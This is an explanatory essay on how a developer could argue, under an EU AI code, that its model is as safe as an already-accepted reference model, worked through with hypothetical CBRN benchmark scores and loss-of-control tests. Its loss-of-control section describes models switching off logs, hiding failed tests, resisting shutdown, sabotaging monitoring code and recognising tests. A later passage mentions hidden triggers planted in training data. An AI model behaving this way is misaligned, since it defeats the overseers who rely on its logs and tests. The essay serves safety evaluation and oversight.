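The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as one risk, so Alder can't make a claim about biology alone. It licenses four private sets of 1,200 questions and sets a margin of 2 points in advance. It then runs both models without refusals, under the same conditions:

| Test | Birch | Alder-1 | Upper limit of Alder-1's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 41% | 39% | 0.1 points |
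| Laboratory protocols | 38% | 37% | 1.1 points |
| Chemistry | 52% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| Radiological and nuclear | 47% | 46% | 1.1 points |

The last column allows for chance and assumes that the models disagree on 20% of the questions in each set. All four limits are below 2 points, so Alder-1 passes. A virologist also reads the 108 virology questions that only Alder-1 got right and finds them spread across the subject, with no cluster around a step that usually stops novices.

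Anyone will be able to retrain Alder-1, so Alder gives both models the same extra week of biology training and tests them again. Birch rises to 46% on virology and Alder-1 to 44%. Alder-1 had no new biology data in its main training, and both models are free to download, so Alder sees no other difference that should make its model more dangerous. Alder could still be wrong, but another company could check each step of its argument.

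Alder can therefore skip the outside evaluation for this risk. It still has to complete its own evaluation, and it should explain in its report what would invalidate the claim, such as a new study in which novices succeed with Birch's help.

### Why the loss-of-control claim fails

Alder-1 and Birch both score 54% on a written test of whether a model can identify what it is and recognize when someone is testing it. But people used Birch mostly as a chatbot, while Alder-1 will edit code overnight on customers' systems, sometimes including the code that records its actions. METR's draft has a similar scenario, in which a model that writes much of a company's monitoring software gets a chance to sabotage it. Alder can foresee such a situation, so its model fails the scenario condition regardless of its test score.

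Alder doesn't need a huge study to find out how serious the problem is. Two staff could probably run these tests in about three weeks:

1. Put both models in the same agent software and give them 60 tasks that would take a skilled person between half an hour and eight hours.
2. Put both in 300 situations where they could switch off a log, hide a failed test or resist a shutdown, and count how often they do.
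3. Repeat the situations in which either model misbehaved, and a sample of the others, with details that make them look like ordinary customer work, in case the models recognise a test.

If the first test shows that Birch does as well as Alder-1 once it has the same software, anyone could already have built such an agent from Birch, so the scenario isn't really new. Alder could then rewrite its claim, provided that Alder-1 also misbehaves no more often than Birch in the other tests.

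Suppose instead that Birch can handle tasks of up to two hours and Alder-1 can handle tasks of up to six. The difference is real, and Alder needs outside evaluators for this risk. METR's August draft puts a model in a higher risk tier for loss of control if it succeeds at least half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours. Alder's six-hour figure comes from ordinary software tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to METR's threshold, but it is close enough to justify a careful look. Alder should start searching for evaluators before its own tests are finished, because if it starts late and finds none in time, it can't count that as a failed search.

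### Questions for a reviewer

The reviewer might be Alder's own board member for risk, an official at the AI Office, or a large customer that has asked to see the argument. All the conditions must hold, so it makes sense to start with the questions that are cheapest to answer and stop if one of the answers is plainly inadequate:

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Which risk, which two versions and which duties does the claim cover? | "The models are equivalent" |
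| 2. Who decided that the reference model was acceptable, and after what tests? | Its release date is the only evidence |
| 3. What do you know about the reference model that isn't in its published documents? | A link to its system card |
| 4. What scenarios did you consider, and when did you write them? | They would fit any model, or staff wrote them after seeing the scores |
| 5. Who chose the benchmarks and margin, and when? | No dated record, or one benchmark out of several that staff ran |
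| 6. Did you run both models under the same conditions, without refusals? | The reference score comes from another company's website |
| 7. What differences did you look for, and why did you stop looking? | "None known", with no list of checks |
| 8. What would make you withdraw the claim? | Only a disaster |
| 9. Who watches for news about the reference model? | Nobody in particular |

The second and seventh questions are probably the most revealing, because a developer can have excellent statistics and still answer both badly. Alder's biology claim does well on the second question because of the institute's study.

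GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk mostly cover a model's standard public release and less consistently cover other arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted users a less restricted version. A similarity claim about the public release shouldn't extend to the version those users have.

Reviewers should be willing to accept a similarity claim when the argument for it is strong. If they ask for a full outside evaluation regardless, developers have no reason to prepare their arguments as carefully as Alder did for biology.

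### Saying when the testing stopped

Many choices in a similarity claim look technical but involve judging how much risk to accept. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers should have to disclose such choices, including what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where these judgements arise. Developers would explain what they decided at each point, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

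One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. This is a cautious choice when a company wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because it assumes that the model could have done whatever it refused to do. In a similarity claim, the same choice can have the opposite effect:

| | Reference model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
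| Correct answers | 40% | 46% |
| Refusals | 10% | 2% |
| Score if refusals count as successes | 50% | 48% |

The new model gives more correct answers but appears weaker, because the rule adds 10 points to the reference model's score and only 2 to the new model's. A reviewer who saw only the final scores would have no reason to object.

The decision to stop testing is just as important, because only known differences count under the Code. If developers had to report how long they tested and why they stopped, for example "we tested for deception for two days and stopped because the release was due", the AI Office could ask for more testing.

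Martino Lena writes that developers don't have to disclose these judgements as decisions. That is largely true, although signatories must keep track of key decisions and show them to the Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for. A standard list would solve this and let the Office see whether one company always stops earlier than the others.

Some companies would surely fill the list with stock phrases, and disclosure alone doesn't improve a bad decision. A developer can do more by deciding in advance how much testing to do and explaining any later change. For a small company such as Alder, writing this down might take a page.

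### When the reference model loses its status

Suppose that Alder releases its model in March 2027, and that on 1 June researchers publish a trial in which novices grow a virus with Birch's help. Birch can no longer serve as a safe reference model for biological risk. Under the Code, Alder then has six months, until 1 December, to do one of two things:

- find another safe reference model and show that Alder-1 is similarly safe or safer than that one
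- complete every part of the process it skipped, including the outside evaluation

The first option works only if the problem is specific to the old reference model. If someone had planted a hidden trigger in the reference model's training data, a separately trained model with similar scores might well be free of it, and its developer could reasonably look for another reference. Here the problem is what Birch can do, so any model with similar scores is now suspect, including most possible replacements. Alder-1 is even more suspect because Alder built it from Birch, so it may have inherited whatever made Birch dangerous.

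Alder should therefore choose the second option. A public search of 20 business days and an evaluation of another 20 would take eight weeks, or perhaps four months with contracts and delays. Six months is a fairly generous limit, and during that time people can keep using a model that no outsider has tested for biological risk and whose main safety argument no longer holds.

Alder's other duties still apply during the six months. It must update its Model Report within a reasonable time, and if it concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must act, restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. The grace period is best understood as time to finish the missing work while the risk is uncertain. METR's draft gives no grace period when a similarity claim fails for another reason, such as a change in the new model.

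The Code doesn't specify whether the six months begin on the day the evidence appears or the day the developer accepts it. It also doesn't require anyone to warn companies that rely on a failed reference model. Those companies would probably notice a published trial, but Birch's maker might report a serious incident only to the AI Office, in confidence. Only the Office could tell from the Model Reports which other models depend on Birch. It could keep a list and alert all their developers on the same day.

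A developer can shorten the exposure by agreeing on terms with an outside evaluator before release, so that testing can begin within days. If it hosts the model itself, it can also block virology questions while it waits for the results. Alder published its parameters in March, so in June it can stop offering the download and warn users, but it can't do anything about the copies they already have.
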